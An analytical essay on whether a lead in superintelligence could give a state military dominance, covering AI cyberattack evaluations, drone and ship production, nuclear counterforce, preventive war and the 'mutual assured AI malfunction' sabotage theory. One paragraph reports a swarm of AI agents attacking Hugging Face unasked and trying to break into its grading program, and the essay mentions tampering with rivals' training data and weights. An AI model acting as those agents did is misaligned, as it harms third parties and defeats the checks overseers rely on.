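In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The difference is larger than the six-step gap suggests, because an attacker who stops at step 16 may have some stolen passwords, while one who finishes controls the company's computers.

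In response to results like these, the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* describes a future in which the balance tilts dramatically towards whoever uses such models first. The same article cites a senior US official who said that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's attack in two of ten attempts. The first lead in this ability therefore lasted about a month, but it was one American company's lead over another, and open-weight Chinese models took longer to improve.

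AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and lacked some of the protective software that a real company would use. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A human team that saw an alarm might have cut off the infected machines before the attack went further. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

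Some evidence has since come from outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, without being asked, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei says the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but it would not amount to military dominance. Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, some of it to Russian companies, but Ukraine went on fighting.

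Military networks are harder to attack than most companies' networks. The important ones are often separate from the internet, and many run unusual software, so an attacker may need a spy or months of work to get in. The effects of an attack also wear off. About an hour before its invasion in February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces relied on. Ukrainian units used other links and soon had new satellite terminals.

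Defenders can use a superintelligence too, if they have one. The leader could repair its own systems first and then attack a rival that had only weaker models. This is probably the most plausible way for a lead of months to produce a sudden military advantage. To turn that advantage into dominance, the leader would need to disable most of the rival's important systems at once and then do something decisive before technicians restored them. For example, hacking might disable an air-defence network for a night, but the leader would still need aircraft and missiles to strike targets during that time.

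### Drones and ships

A model can write a better drone guidance program in an afternoon, but people then have to make the motors, batteries and explosives, test the drone in rain and under jamming, and teach soldiers to use it. Drones are about the quickest serious weapon to produce, but Ukraine made roughly two million in 2024 only after nearly three years of full-scale war, and with many parts from China.

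Aschenbrenner expects robot factories that multiply rapidly, so the important number is their doubling time. If the leader's new factories start out making one drone for every 50 its rival makes, and the rival's output stays the same, the leader has to double its output between five and six times to catch up.

| Time to double output | Time to match the rival |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 years 8 months |
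| 3 months | 1 year 5 months |
| 5 weeks | 6½ months |

The leader's factories would have to double about every five weeks to catch up within a seven-month lead. The starting ratio is hypothetical, but even at a more favorable one to ten, they would still have to double every nine weeks. A country that already made most of the world's drones would not need to catch up, which is one reason China might turn a lead in AI into drones faster than the United States would.

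Ships take far longer to bring into service. Builders laid the keel of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford in 2009, and the Navy commissioned it in 2017. It took until late 2021 to get all eleven weapons elevators working, and the ship began its first full-length deployment in 2023. A superintelligence might have designed better elevators, but it would still have had to wait for shipyards, welders, sea trials and a trained crew of several thousand.

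Wartime shipbuilding gives reason to expect some of this to speed up. In 1941 an American yard needed about eight months to build a Liberty ship, a type of cargo vessel. By 1943 the average was around six weeks. The design was simple, and new yards welded together large prefabricated sections. Good planning by humans achieved that, so a superintelligence with political backing could probably achieve a lot. But the speedup took about two years and an enormous workforce, and a carrier is much more complicated than a Liberty ship.

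Bauschard is therefore right that drones "do not materialize" just because a model scores higher on a test. This objection is strong if the lead lasts months, but much weaker if it lasts five years, because the leader could use that time to build new factories and use them to build more.

### What defenders can still do

Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's missile attack on Israel in April 2024. He writes that Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles because their technology was better. Two years later the United States fought Iran directly, this time using frontier AI to help find and rank targets, and the results were less one-sided.

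The figures come from an essay by Paul Scharre of CNAS that the news site Arab48 published in Arabic translation. American forces controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. One was an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million radar plane, whose loss left the Air Force with 15 E-3s. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government still controlled the Strait of Hormuz and the United States had not achieved its aims.

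The war with Iran illustrates the difference between an advantage and dominance. American losses were tiny by the standards of most wars, and Iran didn't win in the air. But Iran, though much weaker, kept hitting expensive targets with cheap weapons and held on to what its enemy most wanted to take away. Scharre expects more of this because, he argues, drones and AI are available to nearly everyone, whereas the United States was far ahead in stealth and precision weapons.

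Nobody used a superintelligence against Iran, so the war doesn't show what one would do. A superintelligence might have found the launchers, or designed an interceptor cheap enough to use against every drone. Both are plausible, but a defender could respond by moving the launchers more often or sending more drones. A defender with an AI seven months behind the leader's could also use it to help think of responses. A large nuclear power can also threaten to retaliate even after losing every conventional battle.

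The third premise seems most likely to hold against a small country that has few weapons and no access to good AI. For it to hold against China, the leading state would need much more than a better model.

### A leader who keeps control and uses the advantage

Amodei says that Chinese projects would first risk losing control of their AI and would dominate democracies only if they avoided this. Bauschard therefore isn't quite fair when he accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming that a superintelligence in Chinese hands will obey the Chinese government. The United States would also have to keep control of its AI to gain dominance, and it also matters who in the United States gives the orders.

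A leader that keeps control may still choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, and some people wanted it to use the monopoly to force a settlement on the Soviet Union, but it never did. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman answered the blockade with an airlift. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

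Truman had moral and political reasons for restraint, and he also lacked the means for a decisive attack on the Soviet Union. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 atomic bombs, few crews trained to drop them and poor maps of Soviet targets. The Red Army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Three years after Hiroshima, the atomic monopoly had therefore not yet given the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

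Proponents of the dominance argument can answer that another leader might have behaved differently, and that a threat can be enough. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby notes that atomic bombs were dropped only when one country had them. He thinks a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising for that reason. His example shows that a monopoly makes a weapon easier to use. It is weaker evidence that the user can then dominate the world, because the bombs fell on a country that was already close to defeat.

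The length of the lead also matters. Truman had four years to decide, but a president with a seven-month lead would have to trust the AI's plan, choose to act on it and complete it before the rival caught up. Checking whether the plan would work would use up some of those seven months.

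## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The strongest objection to the idea that a lead in superintelligence would bring dominance is that a rival can keep this capability without having the best technology. Even if the leader won every air battle and shut down half its rival's economy, the rival could still threaten to destroy a city such as New York.

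Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about the outcome and will run greater risks has the advantage, even if it is much poorer. They made this argument in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and later explained it to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, yet they still can't make it do what it really doesn't want to do. Superintelligence could make the leading state even richer, but that would not remove this limit on coercion while the rival's nuclear weapons can survive an attack.

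To remove it, the leader would need a nearly perfect counterforce strike, meaning an attack on the rival's nuclear forces instead of its cities. It would have to:

1. find every missile submarine at sea and every mobile launcher on land;
2. destroy them almost at once, together with the missiles in silos and the bombers;
3. disable the command systems that would order retaliation;
4. intercept any missiles that survive.

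### Silos

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building more than an enemy can hit. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was eroding the first two protections. The clearest change was better accuracy, which owed little to AI. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 better navigation and guidance had raised that chance to about 90%, according to Lieber and Press's summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Two warheads per silo would raise it to 99% if their failures were independent.

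A country that gets enough warning can launch its silo-based missiles before an incoming warhead destroys them. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), which makes the most detailed technical case that a large AI lead could undo deterrence, says a submarine near the coast could fire on a flatter path and cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. Better software can do little to shorten these flight times, so AI would help an attacker more by confusing or delaying the defender's warning.

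### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies listen for submarines. Submarines are now so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. It might detect a signal across a thousand recordings that is too weak for an analyst to notice in one.

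That would solve the information problem, but a state would still need sensors in the water. An underwater drone that could detect a quiet submarine 5 km away would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole Pacific would take roughly two million drones, all of which need power and a way to report detections. Pimpale expects AI to make large satellite constellations cheap enough to help, including satellites with lasers that could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. That depth seems optimistic, since aircraft that map the seabed with lasers usually detect objects only a few tens of metres down. He accepts that satellites would detect submarines only briefly and that drones would have to follow them.

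It takes far fewer drones to wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it leaves. Lieber and Press say that at times in the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy claims only that the US Navy was good at tracking them because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland. Russian and Chinese submarines now tend to stay closer to home, where their own navies can hunt for drones and play recordings of submarines as decoys.

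Tom Stefanick, a researcher whom Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. American ones are probably the safest. In an exchange over Lieber and Press's original article, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that it gave no valid technical basis for doubting the submarines' safety (*New Era or New Error?*, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019). An attacker would also have almost no margin for error, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

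### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Finding these trucks is mainly an information problem, similar to the work Maven's vision programs already do. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Engineers could also train a model on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing.

A sighting of a mobile launcher is useful only if it is still recent when the warhead lands. A launcher driving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 310 square kilometres. Unclassified studies usually assume that the attacker would cover the whole area with nuclear explosions, so an attacker with more recent sightings needs far fewer warheads. The defender can respond by driving faster, since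 doubling the speed quadruples the area.

Other defences are just as simple. Crews can hide under bridges, hang netting over roads and send out decoy trucks. Li's older study, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, found that China's DF-31 missiles might not survive an American nuclear attack, but that fairly simple countermeasures could stop a planned radar satellite system from tracking them continuously. A modern radar constellation could be much larger and would work at night and through cloud, but it would still have to tell good decoys from real launchers.

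The defender can also use AI to design the decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist of RAND calls AI a potential "fog of war machine" that could help the hider more than the searcher. The attacker must see through every deception because the defender needs only a few to work.

### Command systems

The American system for nuclear command has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command aircraft and radio links. Some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground. An attacker may know exactly where such a bunker is and still be unable to destroy it with a direct nuclear hit, a problem that better intelligence analysis would not solve.

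Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to make a sudden difference to nuclear deterrence, as in conventional war. A model might find a flaw in the software that carries launch orders. Winter-Levy thinks exploiting such a flaw could at least give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. But the attacker can't rehearse on the real network, because a failed attempt would look like the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete knowledge of some of the best-guarded systems in the world.

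Disabling the command system may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed, and it may contain an order to fire. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. An attacker who cut every link to Moscow might therefore trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

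### Missile defence

An interceptor has to hit a warhead moving through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. Better software could predict the warhead's path and help tell it from a decoy. The remaining challenge is mostly to produce enough interceptors and have them in the right place. Winter-Levy mentions that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

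Pimpale thinks AI could change this by the mid-2030s. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If automated design and manufacturing cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender would spend only a tenth as much. He envisages tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit.

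Pimpale's example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but his own cost figures support a smaller saving. At two rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, a rocket would still cost between a third and a half as much as before. To reach a hundredfold reduction, AI would also have to transform factories and parts suppliers, and Pimpale does expect parts to become much cheaper. Because interceptors in orbit circle the Earth, only a small share of them would be within reach of China when its missiles took off. China could also use its own AI, even if that AI was several months behind, to make missiles and decoys cheaper.

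Some recent evidence favours defence. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that American-built systems in Ukraine have shot down Russian missiles that carried countermeasures, and that much of the literature on decoys relies on a 25-year-old assessment. But those were shorter-range missiles, and a nuclear state has other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack a port without passing near an interceptor.

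### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and on average one launcher survives. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all is 0.999^100, or about 90%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

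Missile defence greatly improves these odds. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the interceptors stop nine out of ten, the chance that a given launcher gets a missile through falls from 1% to 0.1%. This raises a 37% chance of complete success for the strike to 90%.

The attacker's odds can also rise if many launchers can fail for the same reason. Suppose they all receive orders through one command system, and the attacker has a 90% chance of exploiting a flaw that silences it. If the hack works, no launcher fires. If it fails, the attacker still has the original 37% chance of success. The overall chance is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.37), or about 94%, with no improvement in the attacker's ability to find trucks. But the hack doesn't help if the crews have standing orders to fire when they lose contact.

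The attacker can have a shared flaw too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its tracking software mistakes some well-made decoys for launchers.

| Assumption | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|
| 99% per launcher, independent | 37% |
| 99.9% per launcher, independent | 90% |
| 99% per launcher, and interceptors stop 9 in 10 missiles | 90% |
| 99% per launcher, and a 90% chance of silencing all of them | 94% |
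| 99.9% per launcher, but a 5% chance that the tracking software is fooled | 86% |

In the last case, better weapons could never raise the chance above 95%. This is why CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats an AI system that becomes a single point of failure as one of three main sources of risk, along with how large a role people play and whether AI favours attack or defence. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that large models are hard to inspect, so a flaw could spread through a command system before anyone noticed. A state that put the same model in its warning centre, communications and launch units could expose all three to the same flaw.

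These probabilities are invented, and a real attacker would not know its own probabilities. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI has found every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe this and then risk several cities on a plan that nobody had been able to test.

Strategists disagree about how much certainty a leader would want before launching a first strike. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's nuclear weapons would still be pointless, because the other 10% would devastate the United States. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats more credible even if it never made a perfect strike possible. The academics seem right that almost no president would choose to lose two cities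 to win a dispute over Taiwan. But a president who thought nuclear war was about to start anyway might be tempted by a strike that would destroy 90% of the enemy's weapons.

### Long leads and small arsenals

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast a rival can respond. A rival would see new satellites being launched or sensors being placed across the ocean, and would probably have years to build more launchers. It might not notice if a new AI model suddenly extracted much more information from images the United States already had. That sort of breakthrough could happen within a lead of seven months. By itself, though, it would mostly help the United States find mobile launchers, and the rival would still have its submarines and deep bunkers.

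Geist thinks some of these search problems may be beyond even extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is unwilling to make that claim, and nobody can rule out a way of detecting submarines that no human has thought of. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance.

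A lead of several months looks very unlikely to give the United States or China a reliable way to disarm the other, or Russia, though a ten-year lead with the industrial capacity to exploit it might. States with small arsenals have reason to worry sooner. Lieber and Press expected the strongest powers to keep their own weapons safe while weaker ones struggled to, and North Korea has few places to hide its weapons and no modern missile submarines. Even so, its arsenal might deter an attack. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who think that even a small chance of losing a city would stop most attackers.

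### The danger of believing that deterrence is failing

A government can react before it has proof that its weapons are vulnerable. In the launcher example, a rival that builds another 100 launchers cuts the attacker's chance of complete success from 37% to 13%. Adding warheads is therefore a sensible response for each state, even if it leaves everyone less safe. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicted arms races for this reason. China was already expanding its forces. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from about 350 deliverable ones at the time of the paper. China had several reasons to expand, so this growth isn't evidence that AI caused the expansion.

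A frightened state may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before anything has exploded. This protects its silo-based missiles from a surprise strike, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Or the state may let officers in the field fire if they lose contact with the capital. An attacker would gain less from hacking the command system, but more people could start a war by mistake or without permission. Faster trucks and radio silence make launchers harder to find, but they also make accidents more likely.

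These dangers are greatest in a crisis. A leader who expects to lose the country's missiles soon has a reason to fire them before that happens, and the other side's leader, knowing this, has a reason to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) warns that AI could add to the pressure by shortening the time for decisions and leaving leaders unsure of the military balance. CNAS also worries about conventional systems that have nuclear roles. For example, if a satellite helps to guide conventional missiles and also warns of nuclear attack, hacking it to disrupt the missile guidance could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

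Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, the states that are losing have reason to take very risky steps before it is too late, possibly including attacks on the leader's AI projects. In either case, American officials gain little by telling Beijing that a lead in AI will be decisive. Lalwani recommends that governments be careful how they talk about racing to such a "wonder weapon".

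### Human control over nuclear use

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the agreement is not binding.

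Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement. Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

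This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who only clicks "approve" is still involved. The Chinese account is also vaguer, as the state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The 2024 sentence therefore remains the clearer commitment on nuclear use, though Russia is not a party to either one.

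Neither commitment addresses AI's role before the decision in much detail. CSIS's *Left of Launch* lists four areas where nuclear forces can use AI: security, intelligence and warning, modelling, and maintenance. Warning is the most delicate because it shapes what a president believes in the few minutes available. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 experts and reported concern that a human in the loop may not be enough if that person receives unreliable information (NTI 2025). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that nuclear states formally commit to keeping a human in the loop and agree on what that requires in practice.

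In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He could see that the satellite and radar data conflicted. If an AI model had merged them into a single alert marked "high confidence", he would still have reviewed the alert, but with much less reason to doubt it.

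## How a rival state might respond to a lead

A state that fears a rival's lead in AI can try to catch up, sabotage the rival's projects, go to war before the lead takes effect, or negotiate. It may well do several of these at once. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union stole American bomb designs and built its own bomb while its diplomats discussed international control of atomic energy at the UN.

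Catching up is the natural choice for a state only months behind, as China is, because it doesn't risk a war. Sabotage becomes more attractive if the follower expects to run out of time to catch up and the leader's projects are few, large and easy to reach. War is most likely when the follower thinks it could win now but would lose later. An agreement requires that both sides fear something more than they want to win, and that each has some way to check on the other.

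So far China mostly seems to be catching up. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe experts who see the competition as gradual and do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. Mazarr adds that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

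### How the options change as AGI approaches

CNAS divides the choices facing Washington and Beijing into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it.

While two rival states are both still pursuing AGI, each can hope to build it first, so spying and higher spending make more sense than violence. An agreement would also require less of them at this stage, because neither would have to give up something it already has. The United States and China are probably still in this phase.

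The danger is likely to be greatest when one state is close to a breakthrough, because its rival can still try to prevent it but has little time. The United States might act this way as well as China. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, wants Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He has also said that US agencies should prepare for measures as extreme as military strikes on Chinese data centres.

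Once one state has AGI, a rival can no longer prevent its invention by bombing a data centre. The leader can keep copies of the model's weights in several places, so it would lose computing power but not the model. The rival would probably gain more from stealing a copy. The leader has to decide whether to use its advantage to stop the rival from getting AGI too.

If both states have AGI, accidents become a larger part of the problem. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on each side react to each other before any leader understands what is happening. He thinks hotlines may be too slow unless governments prepare them in advance.

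CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government could then believe that its rival was about to reach AGI when the rival was still years away or had already reached it. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to come gradually, through many small steps, and to reach some fields long before others, so he thinks no single moment will let one state impose its will on everyone. That would give a rival less reason to panic, but it would also make it harder to know when to act.

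### Why a rival might fight now

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In 1914 the German general staff believed that Russia would complete its rearmament by about 1917, and its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, preferred to fight before then. Russia could not convincingly promise not to use its new strength.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the standard account of this problem. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the split that a war would produce. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to agree. They have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,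 applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

In a simple example of the commitment problem, two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The state that leads in AI would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ next year. The winner takes all the remaining prizes, and each side loses *c* by fighting.

If the rival fights now, it wins both prizes with probability 1 − *p*₁, so it can expect 2(1 − *p*₁) − *c*.

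If the rival waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year the leader only has to offer what the rival could get by fighting then, which is 1 − *p*₂ − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2 − *p*₂ − *c*. The rival does better by fighting now if *p*₂ is more than twice *p*₁.

Suppose *p*₁ is 0.4 and *p*₂ is 0.9. (A leader in AI could easily be the underdog today, for instance in a war close to the rival's coast.) Fighting now is worth 1.2 − *c* to the rival, and waiting is worth 1.1 − *c*, so the rival fights even though the leader has offered it everything available this year.

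Both states would prefer a deal that gave the rival 0.6 in each year. The rival would get 1.2 in total and the leader 0.8, and both would avoid the losses of war. But next year the leader could expect 0.9 − *c* from a war, which is better than the 0.4 it promised to accept, unless its losses from fighting would be very large. The rival knows this, so it can't rely on the promise. The deal can fail in this way even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken.

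The cost of war seems to cancel out only while it is small. If *c* is above 0.1, the rival would not fight next year for a 10% chance of winning. The leader could then offer it nothing, and waiting would be worth exactly 1.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Fight now | Wait | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.05 | Fight |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Fight |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Wait |

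Both sides would lose far more in a nuclear war than a quarter of a year's prize. In the model, a nuclear-armed China therefore has little reason to attack the United States over AI, unless it expects the war to stay limited or thinks AI will soon remove its ability to retaliate.

The rival also has to be fairly sure of what is coming before it fights. Suppose it thinks *p*₂ will either jump to 0.9 or stay at 0.4. When the cost of war is low, it should fight only if it thinks the jump is more than 80% likely. Forecasts of superintelligence are far less certain than that.

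A longer expected lead, by contrast, makes the rival more willing to fight. With ten yearly prizes instead of two, and a lead that lasts to the end, the rival fights if *p*₂ exceeds *p*₁ by only about 11%. A rise from 0.4 to 0.45 would be enough. A rival therefore has most reason to fight when it expects the lead to be permanent, which is the kind of lead some officials say the winner of the AI race will have.

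### What the model leaves out

The rival in this example can only fight or wait, but a real one can also copy the leader's models or build more missiles, both of which would reduce *p*₂. It would also have to consider whether a war would stop the leader's AI. If the weights survived and the leader responded by doubling its spending, the rival would have suffered the losses of a war and still faced the shift in power.

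Besides making offers, the leader can try to reassure its rivals. In a dissertation at Emory University, Philipp Fuerst uses game theory to argue that people overrate the danger of power shifts. He argues that rising states have strong reasons to reassure declining ones that the shift they fear isn't coming, and finds that such reassurance is common and often works. A leader in AI could try this by slowing a project or letting outsiders examine it, though this would be harder for a government that has told its voters it intends to win.

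Kreps and colleagues disagree about the effect of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states that can't see each other's progress assume the worst. She would prefer development to be fast and visible, although she expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage worries more about speed. He argues that the Cold War rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual deterrence, while the balance in AI could change within weeks, and a frightened state might strike on incomplete information. In the numerical example, doubt makes the rival wait, but only because the rival weighs both possibilities. A government that plans for the worst case would act as Kreps and Brundage fear.

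History suggests that governments often wait. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, and the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, partly because some officials did not think a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very much. China tested its bomb the next month. The advisers might have chosen differently if they had expected the arsenal to bring China world domination.

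### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that doesn't want to accept a rival's lead or go to war over it could try to sabotage the rival's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on the threat of such sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Schmidt used to run Google. The three called their theory "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

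They expect a state to move through roughly these steps:

1. **Spying.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where, and who works on it.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or recruited insiders tamper with training data, code or weights, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. They may take the fault for an ordinary bug.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker shuts down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant and no longer cares who notices.
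4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or saboteurs damage the data centre itself. The three authors think this will probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens other things that the rival values.

Each state knows that the other can do this, so, according to the theory, neither dares to make a serious bid for sole control of superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is real. A frontier project needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the company needs for the race.

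IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates a prediction from a piece of advice that readers often confuse with it. The prediction, which could be right even if the advice is bad, is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The advice is that the United States and China should advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other, because this is the safest likely route.

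Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they propose ways to make the situation less volatile. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would escalate. Governments would also avoid heavily protecting their AI projects, since a rival might take this as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would put large data centres away from cities and eventually let inspectors in.

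### Whether the threat would deter anyone

About a week after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published RAND's reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing its AI project, because giving up the project would leave the state about as badly off as losing it to an attack.

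An example with invented numbers illustrates this objection and its limits. Suppose that success would be worth 100 to the leader and that sabotage would stop the project nine times out of ten. Trying is still worth 10 on average, while giving up is worth nothing, so the chance of sabotage alone doesn't deter the leader. But the leader also has to pay for protection and for any hardware that an attacker destroys. If those costs exceed 10, it should give up.

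Hendrycks and Khoja similarly reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway, because the state has to spend resources on protection and may choose safer methods. They add that if it ignores every warning, its rivals will at least know what it intends. They also doubt that any state would keep racing if it expected such a strong response. RAND's objection seems right about pure sabotage, and the reply is right that sabotage can reduce the temptation to race. How much it reduces it depends on how valuable the leader thinks superintelligence is, and the theory assumes that it is worth almost anything.

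In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, and attackers harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on reliable retaliation or on identifying attackers, because a state would sabotage a project to stop it, not to punish an earlier attack. That answers the objection, but, as Mazarr points out, it also makes the comparison with mutual assured destruction misleading. In the Cold War each side was fairly safe because neither could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM striking first is the normal response.

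### Detection

A state can sabotage a dangerous AI project only if it can recognise one. Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). First, watching a rival's chips and data centres doesn't reveal improvements in its algorithms. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less hardware than they expected. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Third, spies have to watch many laboratories in many places. Fourth, the spying itself may cause a crisis, since an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

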